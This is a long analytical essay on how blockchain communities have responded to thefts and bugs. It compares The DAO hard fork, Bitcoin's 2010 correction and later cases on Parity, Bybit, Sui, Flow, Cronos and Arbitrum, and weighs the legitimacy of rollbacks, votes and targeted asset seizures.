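Doing nothing would have cost The DAO's investors between 30% and 100% of their money, according to an estimate on the technical blog Hacking Distributed (2016). The range was wide because the attacker might still have gone after the 70% of the ether that volunteers had rescued. The volunteers had used the same flaw as the attacker to move that ether to their own fund, intending to return it, but the fund, like every child DAO, had the flaw too.

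Ethereum Classic's supporters argue that the volunteers could also have kept attacking the attacker's fund, repeatedly moving the ether so that nobody could withdraw it, until the attacker gave up. They consider the last 30% "as good as recovered". That seems too confident, because the volunteers would have had to outlast an unknown opponent for an unknown length of time. Investors would have been missing almost a third of their money in the meantime.

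Developers first tried to freeze The DAO's funds. Miners, who added blocks of transactions to the chain as validators do today, could impose a freeze if most of them agreed to a soft fork, a change that only tightens the rules. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) explained how miners could vote by raising or lowering the limit on computation per block. If the limit was 4 million units or less at block 1,800,000, updated software would stop The DAO and its child DAOs from paying out. A few approved accounts could then retrieve the ether and return it. Szilágyi stressed that a vote for the freeze was not consent to a hard fork.

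On June 28, two days before the freeze was due to begin, the blog Hacking Distributed described a serious weakness in it. Ethereum charges a fee for computation even if a transaction fails, which makes it expensive to flood the network. Under the freeze, miners would often have had to run a transaction to find out whether it touched The DAO, and then discard it without collecting a fee, so anyone could have kept them busy for free. The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that leads much of Ethereum's development, confirmed the problem the same day. Lange (2016) suggested in *Security Alert* that miners vote the freeze down until somebody found a better solution. The miners voted it down, and nobody found a safe version in time.

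A freeze would have trapped the attacker's share permanently unless a later change released it, and investors would have recovered only 0.7 ether for each ether they had put in. A hard fork could return all their ether, but it had to happen before the attacker's waiting period ended.

### The state change at block 1,920,000

The new software moved ether without a signed transaction or an instruction from a smart contract. At the start of block 1,920,000, it took all the ether from a list of accounts belonging to The DAO and its child DAOs and credited it to a refund contract. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) calls this an "irregular state change" and notes that Ethereum's general rules did not change. According to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016), the block was mined on July 20, 2016, and about 12 million ether moved. This included the ether that the volunteers had rescued.

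The fork was closer to a very unusual compensating action than to a rollback. The software erased no blocks, and even the attacker's transactions remain in the record. If Ben had paid Cleo 5 ether on the day after the attack, she would still have had it after the fork. Fortune (2016) nevertheless described the fork as "a full rollback of the malicious DAO transactions", and many people still call it a rollback.

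Ethereum Classic's supporters think the fork was worse than a rollback because people overrode one particular contract by hand. They have a point about fairness, since a rollback treats everybody's transactions alike, whereas here people picked out a single dispute and decided it. But a rollback would have wiped out a month of payments by people who had nothing to do with The DAO, and it is hard to see why they should have lost those payments for the sake of consistency.

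The refund contract paid 1 ether for every 100 tokens. Some investors had paid more because the price rose during the sale, and the fund's trustees, known as curators, had to distribute the difference. An investor who had paid 1.2 ether for 100 tokens could get 1 ether from the contract and would have to get the other 0.2 from the curators. Wilcke (2016) set out these terms in *To fork or not to fork*, five days before the fork.

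The contract paid whoever held the tokens. Suppose Ana had panicked after the attack and sold her 100 tokens to Ben for 0.6 ether. Ben could have redeemed them for 1 ether, making a profit of 0.4 ether, but Ana would still have lost money. The fork restored the fund's money but did not compensate everyone the attack had hurt.

### The coin vote and the miners

Wilcke wrote that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. Still, the Foundation had to choose a default setting for Geth, its widely used Ethereum software. Anyone who updated Geth without thinking about The DAO would end up on whichever side the default selected. The Foundation chose the default by a coin vote, in which each ether counted as one vote.

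More than 85% of the votes favoured the fork, but turnout was low. In *Proof of Stake*, a collection of his essays, Buterin puts the turnout at only 4.5% of all ether, which would mean that the owners of less than 4% of all ether voted for the fork. The fork's opponents put turnout at 6%, and Mougayar, an adviser to the Foundation, reported that 1,325 addresses took part. *Introduction to Ethereum governance*, on Ethereum's official website, says that most people did not know about the vote and that it left out everyone who used Ethereum without holding ether.

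The opponents said that a single address cast a quarter of the votes, and that the count took place within 12 hours of the announcement, while half the world was asleep. The large voter probably did not change the result, because even if that address voted yes, about 80% of the other votes were also yes. The short notice is a better complaint, because nobody can know how the holders of the remaining 95% of ether would have voted.

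The share of miners who followed the fork may overstate their approval of it. Roughly 85% were working on the new chain when the fork took place. Ethpool, a group of miners who shared their earnings, supported the fork even though 65% opposed doing so in a vote it held. Some users suspected last-minute manipulation of that vote. All the other major pools were going to the new chain, and Ethpool's members would probably have earned nothing on a chain that everyone else had left.

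### Arguments for the fork

The simplest argument was that the attacker had stolen the money. A message in the attacker's name, which may not have been genuine, described the extra ether as a "reward" that the code offered and that the attacker had "rightfully claimed" (Fortune, 2016). The DAO's terms for investors gave this claim some support. They stated clearly that the code set all the terms and overrode any description of it, a principle known as "code is law".

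However, Slock.it wrote those terms for The DAO's investors and could not make promises on behalf of everyone who ran Ethereum's software, so those people owed the attacker nothing. The attacker also wrote a program solely to exploit a mistake, unlike B2C2's programmer in the Quoine case, so even the test that favoured B2C2 would probably have counted against the attacker.

Supporters also pointed to the size of the theft. The attacker held more than 4% of all ether, and some feared this would give a thief too much influence after Ethereum's planned move to proof of stake, a system in which people who lock up ether choose the next blocks. Ethereum Classic's supporters say the system's designers denied this. Buterin had assured users on June 17 that "Ethereum itself is perfectly safe", so the fork's supporters could not argue, as the LME did, that the whole system would fail without intervention.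 They could argue that a heavy loss for so many early enthusiasts would set smart contracts back, as Hacking Distributed warned. That was probably true, but it is an argument for protecting an industry's prospects, and opponents called the fork a bailout.

The best argument for the fork was that it harmed few people. The ether was still in the attacker's fund, so no third party had bought any of it in good faith. Developers could list the affected accounts in advance, check the refund contract and return the money without touching unrelated payments. Almost none of the other cases are like this, because cancelling a share or nickel trade usually hurts someone who relied on it. Only the attacker lost ether in the fork, though other users bore the risk that the network would split.

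### Arguments against it

Ethereum's website had invited people to "build unstoppable applications" and stated that a program on a blockchain would keep working even if somebody bribed or threatened its makers. The Ethereum Foundation then released software that stopped one such program, the DAO. By Fuller's standard, this was the same failure as Quoine's, announcing one rule and applying another.

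In the Foundation's defence, it never controlled Ethereum and could not have guaranteed what other people's computers would do. Anyone who understood the technology knew that its users could change the rules. But most people would not read that possibility into an advertisement, and no published rule had reserved a power to move ether out of a contract. People who had built or bought things on Ethereum because they believed the promise had the strongest complaint, stronger than the attacker's.

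The fork's promoters also had conflicts of interest. Slock.it's founders included the Foundation's former head of communications, and all 11 curators, including Buterin, had worked for the Ethereum project or the Foundation. CoinDesk reported that people close to Ethereum and to The DAO's makers held money in the fund. According to FXStreet (2019), Buterin later replied that he had only about $19,000 at stake, some 50 times less than the average relative to his ether holdings. This is a good answer to the charge of greed, since he would have lost far more from a small fall in the price of ether than he could gain from a refund. It is a weaker answer to the charge that he and the other curators wanted to protect their reputations after lending their names to the fund.

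The voters had conflicts of interest too. The DAO's investors had put in 14% of all ether, about three times as much as took part in the coin vote. They could not vote with the ether inside the fund, but many presumably had more. Nothing stopped them from voting for their own refund, whereas a judge with that kind of interest would have to step aside.

In *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, Arvicco, a supporter of Ethereum Classic, made the most careful case against reversing the theft. He did not claim that taking the money was lawful. He compared blockchain code to gravity, which lets someone push a piano out of a window, though a court can still jail that person if the piano kills a passer-by. He argued that courts should also deal with thefts on a blockchain, because they have laws, procedures and appeals, which a blockchain's users lack. If users make an exception "just this one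 time", he warned, every later victim can ask why another theft deserved special treatment.

This argument would be more convincing if a court could have recovered the money. In July 2016 nobody knew who the attacker was, and a judge cannot move ether without the private key. Ethereum Classic's supporters reply that researchers have since identified the attacker and would have done so sooner without the fork. Perhaps they would have, but the investors had until July 27 to recover the money. Arvicco's objection to the procedure is stronger. The fork's supporters had no rule for deciding which thefts qualified, and the attacker had no hearing or appeal, although an anonymous thief might not have used them.

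### Ethereum Classic and the right to leave

Some miners kept the old chain going under the name Ethereum Classic, though many people had expected it to die. The exchange Poloniex listed its coin (ETC) within days. Everyone who had held ether before the fork now held the same amount on each chain. *Introduction to Ethereum governance* presents the result as a "healthy fork" because two groups with incompatible principles could each have the Ethereum they wanted.

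Someone who opposed Ethereum's fork could keep both their coins and the old rules. Because opponents could refuse the decision so easily, it was less of an imposition than the decisions in the other cases. Elliott, the hedge fund that lost its nickel profits, could stop trading on the LME but could not enforce its cancelled trades on another exchange.

A fork copies the blockchain's records, but not everything its users depend on. Suppose a company issues a token on Ethereum and keeps a dollar in the bank for each one. After a fork there are two tokens but still only one dollar, so the company has to choose which chain to honour, and token holders have to accept its choice. Few people used such tokens in 2016, but the Foundation's money and most developers went to the new chain, which also kept the Ethereum name. Anyone who depended on a particular application had to follow its developers,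 whatever their own view of the fork.

People also need warning if they are to leave safely. A payment signed on one chain was usually valid on the other. If Ben sent 10 ether to an exchange, somebody could copy the transaction onto the old chain and send his 10 ETC too, possibly to an address from which nobody could recover them. Developers knew of these "replay attacks" in advance but did little to prevent them, and the opponents say innocent people lost money. Poloniex said people from the Foundation had repeatedly assured it that hardly anyone was interested in the old chain. The opponents suggest the motive was that preparing for a split would have made one more likely.

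Ethereum Classic's survival also meant that the fork only partly reversed the theft. The volunteers stopped fighting the attacker on the old chain, so the attacker received about 3.5 million ETC. When ETC peaked at 0.4 ether soon afterwards, these coins were worth 1.4 million ether, almost 40% of the original theft, though selling so many at once would have raised much less. The volunteers still held the other 70% of the fund's ETC. Without asking its owners, they sent about half of it to exchanges to sell for ether. The exchanges froze most of it, and the owners eventually got their ETC back through another refund contract.

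The option to leave therefore makes the fork more legitimate for people who held only ether and knew what was happening. It adds much less legitimacy for those who relied on other people's applications or lost coins in the confusion. It also isn't evidence that the majority was right, since people may be able to leave just as easily after an unjust decision.

### Buterin's theory of legitimacy

Buterin returned to the subject in *The Most Important Scarce Resource is Legitimacy* (2021), an essay on his website, vitalik.ca. He calls legitimacy "a pattern of higher-order acceptance". An outcome is legitimate if people generally accept it and do their part, each because they expect the others to do the same. Driving on the right is legitimate in this sense, since it hardly matters which side people choose, but drivers risk a crash if they don't follow the others.

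The theory fits 2016 well. Ethpool's miners joined the fork, even though most of their votes had opposed it, because they expected everyone else to join. Buterin has remarked that Ethereum can attract far more money than Ethereum Classic, although the two have almost the same technology. The theory explains this difference too, since more people expect others to treat Ethereum as the real one.

Buterin lists six ways something can become legitimate: brute force, continuity, fairness, process, performance and participation. The fork did well on performance, because the refunds worked. Continuity favoured the old chain, whose rules had not changed, although the new one kept the name. The fork did badly on participation. As Buterin explained in a 2017 essay on governance, reprinted in *Proof of Stake*, a vote with a low turnout reflects the views of only a few people, and someone with a small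 share of the coins can swing it.

Buterin recognises that this is legitimacy only in the sociological sense, writing that something can be legitimate "even if you personally think that it is horrible". Even an unfair confiscation would pass his test if enough people accepted it.

His example of Steem, a blockchain for social media, shows the danger. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind it, which held about 20% of the coins. Users had long understood that the company would not vote with those coins, and they tried to enforce this. Sun then won control of the chain with the help of coins that exchanges held for their customers. His opponents started a copy of the chain called Hive, which kept everyone's balances except those of Sun and others who had taken part in the takeover. Buterin concludes that the company never really owned its coins, since the users could stop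 it from using them as it liked. The users may have had good reason to resist Sun, but if ownership depends on what most users will accept, it gives little protection to anyone they dislike.

### Bitcoin's correction of 2010

Bitcoin's users had undone a transaction before Ethereum's did. On August 15, 2010, somebody exploited an error in Bitcoin's software to create about 184 billion bitcoins. Fewer than 4 million existed at the time, and the rules allow only 21 million in total. The amounts in the transaction were so large that their sum overflowed, much as a car's odometer returns to zero, so the software did not detect that the transaction paid out far more than it took in.

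Within hours, developers released a version that rejected such transactions. Miners who installed it ignored the faulty block and began a new branch from the block before it. The new branch overtook the old one the next day, and every computer on the network then accepted it. About 50 blocks dropped out of the record.

This was an actual rollback, and in that respect more intrusive than Ethereum's fork. Most ordinary payments from the discarded blocks could go into the new branch, but a dishonest buyer might have spent the same coins elsewhere, and the miners of those blocks lost the 50-bitcoin reward for each block. A bitcoin was then worth only a few cents, and few people relied on the currency for anything important.

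Yet the correction caused far less argument, because Bitcoin's own software had broken the rule that everyone was relying on. Every holder would have been ruined if the new coins had counted, and rejecting them enforced the published rules. In 2016, Ethereum worked as its rules required, and the failure was in The DAO, an application that some of its users had chosen to invest in. Users who had not invested lost nothing directly, and the fork overrode Ethereum's rules for the investors' benefit.

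The distinction gives a blockchain's users a fairly clear limit. They may repair the system they all share, but they should leave each application's losses to the people who chose it. People can know this limit in advance, which is a great merit, even though a bank regulator might object that a large enough application can endanger everybody. The DAO, with 14% of all ether, came closer to this than most applications.

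### Whether the fork set a precedent

Opponents had warned that one rescue would lead to others. Ethereum's users have since had several chances to carry out another. The table compares The DAO with the two best-known later cases.

| Case | Ether affected | Share of all ether at the time | Could the ether move? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | 3.6 million | More than 4% | Not for several weeks | Hard fork and refund |
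| Parity, 2017 | About 514,000 | About 0.5% | No | No intervention |
| Bybit, 2025 | About 400,000 | About 0.3% | Immediately | No intervention |

The company Parity made Ethereum software, including a wallet that required several people to approve each payment. Hundreds of these wallets relied on one shared piece of code. In November 2017, a user took control of that code through a flaw and then deleted it, apparently by accident. The wallets still held their ether but could no longer send it. Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke* puts the loss at $180 million and lists Gavin Wood, a co-founder of Ethereum, among the victims.

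In April 2018 a Parity employee formally proposed to restore the deleted code in a corrected form, which would have let the owners use their wallets again. In a vote weighted by ether holdings, about 55% was against the proposal and 39% was in favor. Parity said it did not want to split the network, and the developers never adopted the proposal.

Parity's victims had a better case than The DAO's investors in one way. Nobody had taken their ether, so restoring it would have cost no one anything, though it would have made everyone else's ether very slightly less scarce. They also had at least as much influence among Ethereum's developers, so if the 2016 rescue had simply been a favour to well-connected people, Wood should have received one too. His case was weaker in that a much smaller share of all ether was at stake, and far more people now depended on Ethereum, would have suffered from a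 split and had seen what happened after the 2016 fork.

Ethereum's users later refused to intervene after thefts from the Ronin bridge in 2022 and the Multichain bridge in 2023. *Introduction to Ethereum governance* describes non-intervention in such cases as the community's policy. FXStreet reported that most respondents to Buterin's 2019 online poll opposed further forks, although anyone could answer the poll.

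The predicted series of rescues has not happened on Ethereum itself. Interventions have continued on other networks, often by much smaller groups, such as Arbitrum's Security Council in 2026. But Arvicco's question about special treatment has become harder to answer, because the DAO's investors got everything back while Parity's users, who had done nothing worse, got nothing and still have frozen wallets. The best available answer may be that Ethereum was a year old in 2016 and its users had not yet settled on a rule.

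The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, tested the policy in February 2025. North Korean hackers tricked its staff into approving a transfer of ether worth about $1.5 billion, some 28 times the dollar value of the ether taken from The DAO. Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of another exchange, publicly asked Buterin whether he would support rolling back the chain. Hayes argued that Ethereum had already given up on irreversible transactions in 2016, so it might as well do so again. He may have been partly teasing, but opponents of the first fork had expected exactly this argument. Blockworks wrote that no serious person in the Ethereum community wanted a rollback and dismissed the debate as an attempt to spread confusion.

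The 2016 method would not have worked against the Bybit theft. The DAO's attacker had to wait weeks to move the ether, but Bybit's thieves could move it to new accounts at once. By the time developers had written and distributed new software, the ether would have passed to other people and across bridges to other chains. Only a true rollback could have caught it all, and that would also have reversed unrelated transactions on a network handling more than a million transactions a day.

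If Cleo had sold 10 ether on an exchange an hour after the theft and withdrawn the dollars to her bank, a rollback would have returned her ether but could not have taken back the dollars. The exchange would have paid for ether it no longer had. Such losses across all exchanges and bridges could easily have exceeded the amount stolen. Bybit instead borrowed and bought enough ether to cover what it owed its customers, so the loss stayed with the company whose staff had approved the transfer.

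## Sui and Flow in 2025: a validator vote and an abandoned rollback

Ethereum's users have left thefts alone since 2016, but people on two smaller blockchains intervened in 2025. On Sui, validators froze about $162 million of stolen assets and then voted to take them back. On Flow, developers planned to erase nearly six hours of everyone's transactions but dropped the plan within two days, after bridge operators objected.

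Flow had a better reason to intervene than Sui if users should repair only the system they all share, as Bitcoin's users did in 2010. Flow's fault was in the network's own software, whereas Sui's validators rescued the users of one exchange. Yet Flow's planned rollback caused a greater outcry from its partners, mainly because of its method.

### The freeze on Sui

On May 22, 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest decentralised exchange on Sui. A decentralised exchange is a set of smart contracts that lets people trade against pools of assets deposited by other users. Chainflow, a company that runs a Sui validator, attributes the theft to an arithmetic overflow, the same type of error that Bitcoin's users had to correct. The attacker moved roughly $61 million across a bridge to Ethereum before validators blocked the attacker's accounts, according to CryptoSlate's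 *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. The rest stayed in two accounts on Sui.

Each validator decided for itself whether to join the freeze, which it could do by listing addresses to ignore in its software's configuration file. A validator's voting power depends on its stake, the coins that it and other holders have locked up with it. A transaction needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with over a third can freeze an account by ignoring it. Chainflow counted 19 entities that together controlled over a third of the stake.

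Nobody voted on the freeze. Chainflow, which took part in the freeze, compared it to stopping the bleeding before treating an injury. The comparison is fair if the treatment follows soon, because a freeze gives people time to think and validators can lift it by editing a file.

### A vote with 90.9% in favour

Cetus could cover the $61 million from its own reserves and a loan from the Sui Foundation, which supports the network. To recover the frozen assets, it needed validators to change Sui's software, because only the attacker had the keys. It asked for a vote, which opened on May 27.

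Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* set out the voting rules. Validators could vote yes, no or abstain, and could not change their vote. Votes were weighted by stake. The proposal would pass if validators holding more than half of the stake voted yes or no, and the yes votes outweighed the no votes. A vote of 26% of the stake in favour and 25% against would have been enough, although validators would still have had to install the new software. Voting could last up to seven days, but could end after two if the remaining votes could not overturn a yes result.

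Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote closed on May 29. The Defiant's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore USD162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* reports that less than 1% voted no, so most of the others abstained or had not yet voted.

This looks far better than the tiny turnout in Ethereum's 2016 coin vote, but Sui holders who had delegated coins to a validator added to its weight even if they had never heard of the vote. Holders who disagreed could move their coins to another validator. Chainflow thought two days was too little time for validators to decide and tell their delegators, and for the delegators to respond. It voted yes anyway, partly because the Foundation had committed to developing guidelines for future cases. Chainflow had proposed a governance process before the theft and would have preferred to have one in place before it was needed.

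The Foundation excluded its own stake from the count to stay neutral, but it kept some influence over the vote. Chainflow warned of conflicts of interest because many validators hold a lot of stake delegated by the Foundation. They earn income from that stake and could lose that income if they displeased the Foundation. The Foundation was also lending to Cetus, which was more likely to repay if it recovered the $162 million. The margin makes it unlikely that these ties decided the result, but the margin is weaker evidence of support if many voters had them.

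### Two transactions and six keys

The upgrade let a chosen address act as the attacker's two accounts, for only one transaction each. The software would identify each transaction by its digest, a short code computed from its contents. Changing the amount or the recipient would change the digest, and the transaction would fail. Like Ethereum's state change in 2016, the upgrade moved assets without the holder's signature. But validators voted before the Foundation had published the two transactions, so they approved only a description of them.

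The assets were to go to a wallet with six keys, any four of which could authorise a payment. Cetus, the Foundation and the security auditor OtterSec held two each. Cetus was supposed to propose payments and OtterSec to check them against the published plan. The Foundation was supposed to sign only if one of the others could not. But Cetus and the Foundation together held enough keys to authorise a payment, so they could have bypassed OtterSec if the Foundation had not kept to its backup role.

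The attacker lost the $162 million, and Cetus took on the loss of the $61 million that had left Sui. No third party had bought the frozen assets, so taking them back did not harm an innocent buyer. The main objection concerns authority, because validators could already ignore an address, but users had no published rule explaining when validators might do this or that they might then give the assets to someone else.

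### Counterfeit tokens on Flow

Flow is a blockchain known for digital collectibles from brands such as Disney and the NBA. Its tokens are objects in a user's account that the software should let people move but never copy. On the night of December 26, an attacker managed to copy tokens by disguising them as ordinary data. Flow (2026) explains in its post-mortem that the attacker obtained small amounts of 13 tokens and duplicated them 42 times in a row. Doubling 0.02 FLOW, the network's own currency, 42 times produces about 88 billion FLOW, the amount the attacker counterfeited.

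The usual check on total supply detected nothing because the attacker had copied existing tokens without using the function that creates new ones. The first warning came at 1:30 a.m. Pacific time, about two hours after the copying began. Validators halted the network at 5:23 a.m. By then the attacker had sent 1.09 billion counterfeit FLOW to exchanges and moved about $3.9 million in assets to other blockchains.

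The attacker had taken nothing directly from users' accounts. Much of the $3.9 million came from pools on decentralised exchanges, where the attacker had swapped counterfeits for ether and digital dollars that other people had deposited. The attacker had also copied claims issued by the Celer bridge and redeemed some for about 298 ether.

### The rollback plan

Flow's developers proposed to restore the network to its state before the attack. Users would have to redo anything they had done since. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Flow Blockchain Faces Backlash Over Rollback Plan After $3.9M Hack*, Flow said it was coordinating with its main partners. But Alex Smirnov, who co-founded deBridge, one of Flow's main bridges, said nobody had told his company about the plan. He had also contacted a large exchange that knew nothing about it.

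Flow's developers spoke to Smirnov after he complained in public, but still intended to go ahead with the rollback. He asked them what it would achieve when the attacker had already moved the stolen assets elsewhere. He and LayerZero, which also connects blockchains, wanted Flow to fix the fault and block the addresses involved. Smirnov urged validators to stop working on a rolled-back chain until Flow had a plan to compensate users, according to Live Bitcoin News' *deBridge Founder Calls for Flow Validators to Halt Network After Rollback*.

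### How a rollback doubles a balance

Suppose Ben moves 1,000 FLOW to Ethereum at 1 a.m. The bridge locks his tokens in a vault on Flow and issues him 1,000 claims on Ethereum, each redeemable for one token. Flow's validators then restore balances to what they were at 11 p.m. Ben gets his 1,000 tokens back and the vault no longer holds them, but he still has his claims because nobody has rolled back Ethereum. If he sells the claims to Cleo, the vault may be empty when she tries to redeem them.

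Ben ought to cover this gap, since he has the same money twice. If nobody can identify him or make him pay, either the bridge operator buys 1,000 tokens for the vault or Cleo bears the loss. On bridges without a vault, a trader pays Ben on Ethereum and takes his tokens on Flow, so a rollback leaves the trader with nothing. Smirnov said deBridge's design, which holds no customer assets, protected the company itself from direct losses.

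Now suppose Ana has 1,000 such claims on Ethereum and moves them to Flow that night. The bridge destroys her claims and releases 1,000 tokens to her from the vault. A rollback returns those tokens to the vault but does not restore her claims, so she has nothing on either chain. The vault again holds enough to repay her, but the bridge operator would have to honour a transfer that Flow's ledger no longer shows. If the bridge runs automatically and nobody can override it, Ana needs compensation from somebody else, most obviously whoever ordered the rollback.

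If Ben and Ana use the same bridge, the two gaps cancel out in its accounts:

| | At 11 p.m. | After both transfers | After the rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's tokens on Flow | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ben's claims on Ethereum | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ana's tokens on Flow | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ana's claims on Ethereum | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens in the vault | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The vault still has one token for every claim, so the bridge loses nothing. But the rollback has in effect moved 1,000 tokens from Ana to Ben, neither of whom was involved in the attack.

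Smirnov raised both problems with Flow, MEXC reported. The problems were real because large transfers had gone through during those hours, including some in digital dollars through LayerZero, according to Coinlive. THORChain, a network for swapping assets between blockchains, had a small loss of this type in 2026. It paid out about 0.0072 bitcoins for 10 litecoins shortly before Litecoin's recent blocks were replaced, according to index.vn's *Litecoin Postmortem*.

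The attacker's own transfers would have caused the same problem. The attacker had exchanged 16.1 million FLOW for about 493 ether through deBridge. A rollback would have erased the FLOW but left the attacker with the ether, so whoever had supplied the ether would have borne the loss. Seizing the counterfeit FLOW could also have hurt that supplier, but it would not have disturbed Ben's and Ana's transfers.

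Smirnov slightly overstated his case when he argued that a rollback would not affect the attacker. A rollback would have erased the 88 billion counterfeit tokens, most of which were still in the attacker's accounts. The network could not reopen safely until someone dealt with those tokens, but dealing with them did not require erasing everyone else's transactions.

### The replacement

On December 28 the Flow Foundation, which supports the network, brought more of the affected parties into its talks. The network reopened the next day with its whole transaction history intact. This differs from the London Metal Exchange case, where the judges thought hearing from Elliott would have changed nothing. The bridge operators could explain what a rollback would do on other blockchains, and Flow also needed them to reconnect afterwards.

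The new plan delayed the restart. On December 27 Flow had hoped to restart within six hours, but most users waited two days. The part of the network that runs Ethereum-style programs did not fully reopen until January 2.

When the network restarted, new software blocked 1,060 accounts from sending anything. Investigators had shortened the list from about 1,500. Only a small share of the blocked accounts belonged to the attacker, and most of the others had received counterfeits while trading on decentralised exchanges. The list covered less than 0.01% of all accounts, and many of the owners regained access within a day.

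A further upgrade gave Flow's Community Governance Council temporary power to take counterfeit tokens from the blocked accounts and destroy them. Flow announced that a "super-majority" of validators had approved this.

Flow also blocked the accounts through which exchanges had received counterfeit tokens, whether or not the exchange cooperated. It argued that the exchanges should have been suspicious of such large deposits from unfamiliar addresses, sometimes more than 100 million FLOW within hours. This resembles the SEC's view that a trader who sees an absurd price is on notice of an error. The argument is reasonable against an exchange that credited the deposits without checking them, but weak against a customer who bought FLOW there at the market price.

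The post-mortem is inconsistent about whether such customers existed. According to its timeline, counterfeit FLOW was being sold on exchanges from 1 a.m., but according to its section on losses, exchanges froze the deposits before anyone could sell them. If customers did buy some, the exchange still owed them FLOW and would have had to replace the counterfeits the council took. Flow (2026) declared all issues resolved on March 6 in a joint statement with Binance, the largest of the exchanges involved, but the statement does not cover how they divided any such loss.

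### The outcome in 2026

In January, the council recovered the last counterfeits held by exchanges. The Foundation arranged to withdraw the council's extra powers the same day, according to Coinlive. Flow's *Token Burn Summary* (2026) records that the council destroyed about 484 million counterfeit FLOW on January 6 and 87.4 billion on January 30.

About 50 million more counterfeit tokens had gone into trading pools, where nobody could tell them from genuine ones. The Foundation used its own funds and bought FLOW on the market to match them, then destroyed 50.3 million tokens on February 23. The three amounts add up to almost exactly the number of counterfeits.

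The Foundation also committed money to restoring the pools and offered replacement assets to holders of the two kinds of Celer claims that the attacker had redeemed. The $3.9 million was not recovered, but Flow could avoid passing much of the loss to third parties because, like Cetus on Sui, it had a sponsor willing to pay.

By March 2026 Binance, Coinbase, Kraken and other large exchanges had restored full service. But three South Korean exchanges, Upbit, Bithumb and Coinone, stopped trading FLOW on March 16, although Flow had listed the first two as unaffected by the attacker's deposits. A court in Seoul declined to suspend their decision, though Flow (2026) stresses that the court left the merits for a full hearing. Upbit alone handles about 70% of South Korea's cryptocurrency trading, according to MEXC. MEXC put the price of FLOW at around $0.04, down from $0.17 before the attack.

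That fall is poor evidence against either plan. The price had already dropped more than 40% soon after news of the attack, and exchanges may have objected to the fault as much as to the response.

### A rollback that went ahead

Cronos, a blockchain linked to the exchange Crypto.com, did carry out a rollback in August 2026. An attacker had inflated the price of a little-traded token, used it as collateral on the lending service Tectonic, and borrowed $120.4 million. Validators halted the network and restored it to the block before the attack, erasing 1 hour and 54 minutes of transactions.

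The Cronos rollback reversed about $111.2 million, but $9.19 million had already left the network, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026). Cronos recovered far more than Flow could have because over 92% of the money was still on the network. Bitquery's *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026) found that the rollback also returned the attacker's own $5 million deposit. More than a week later, Cronos was still working with bridges and exchanges to correct their records.

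Cronos defended the rollback by comparing it with restarting the network unchanged, which would have left the attacker in control of the borrowed assets. It could also have considered taking back only those assets, as Sui's validators had done. That would have been more difficult than on Sui, because the attacker had put about $60 million into a trading pool. Traders at 236 addresses had also made 638 trades in a pool for the manipulated token in one 17-minute period. The rollback undid all of these trades at once, while a targeted remedy would have required somebody to decide which should stand.

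### Does a targeted remedy need broader powers?

The best argument for a rollback is that it needs only an agreement on which block to return to, and treats every later transaction on the chain the same way. A targeted remedy disturbs fewer people, but somebody has to name accounts, stop their owners from using them and take assets without their signatures. Once a network has software for this, a government or a hostile majority may want to use it against someone else.

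However, a rollback treats users equally only within the blockchain. In the bridge example, Ben gains 1,000 tokens and Ana loses 1,000 only because they had moved assets in opposite directions. A rollback also requires great power over a network, even if its operators use it only once. White reports in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that Cronos was easy to halt because it had few validators, many of them controlled by Crypto.com. A group that can erase everyone's transactions from the last two hours can usually also install software that targets one account, so choosing a rollback does little to deny it that power.

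How tightly the validators limit a targeted power matters more. Sui's upgrade allowed only two specified transactions, so whoever carried it out had no choices left. That was possible because the assets were in two known accounts. Flow's council needed more discretion because counterfeits had reached hundreds of other people's accounts. Outsiders could check its actions against the published list of accounts and the promise to withdraw the powers, which they could not have done if the power to correct balances had been open-ended.

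Neither limit would stop a determined majority, since validators could approve another upgrade the next day. But they would have to do so openly and for a named purpose, whereas a standing emergency council can act without asking them again. When a network's assets constantly move across bridges, a narrow, temporary power like this seems less dangerous than a rollback, provided that somebody can identify the assets and pay for those that have already left the network.

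## Arbitrum's Security Council and the stolen funds of 2026

On Sui and Flow, validators had to adopt new software before anyone could take back the stolen or counterfeit assets. Arbitrum, a layer-2 network built on Ethereum, has a standing Security Council that can change its software without a vote. In April 2026 the council moved assets out of a thief's account after an attack on a service called KelpDAO, and in October it did so again after the largest theft in cryptocurrency's history, from the exchange Binance. The council needed less than three days the first time and a few hours the second, but deciding who should get the assets took much longer.

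### The council's powers

Holders of Arbitrum's token, ARB, form Arbitrum DAO, which governs the network through votes weighted by the number of tokens each member holds. They also elect the council's twelve members. A change to the network's core software normally needs a vote followed by weeks of waiting, so that users who dislike the change have time to withdraw their assets. In an emergency, nine council members can make a change immediately by signing it.

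Arbitrum's constitution limits this power to genuine security emergencies, such as a critical vulnerability that could compromise one of the DAO's own networks. The council must explain any emergency action afterwards. The DAO had therefore reserved the power before any theft, but in broad terms, much as the London Metal Exchange (LME) had done with the rule it used to cancel nickel trades.

The lawyer jemhs, who analysed the April action in a Substack essay, notes that all the major general-purpose layer-2 networks still give somebody such powers. A widely used scheme that grew out of a 2022 essay by Buterin sorts networks into stages of maturity. At the last stage a council can do little more than fix bugs, and none of the large networks had reached it.

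### The attack on KelpDAO

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its owner has locked up to earn a return. A bridge kept rsETH on Ethereum as backing for claims on other networks. On April 18, 2026, an attacker got the bridge to accept a false message from another network, and it released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that KelpDAO had set up the bridge to rely on a single verifier, so one false confirmation was enough. LayerZero, the company whose system carried the message, attributed the attack to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

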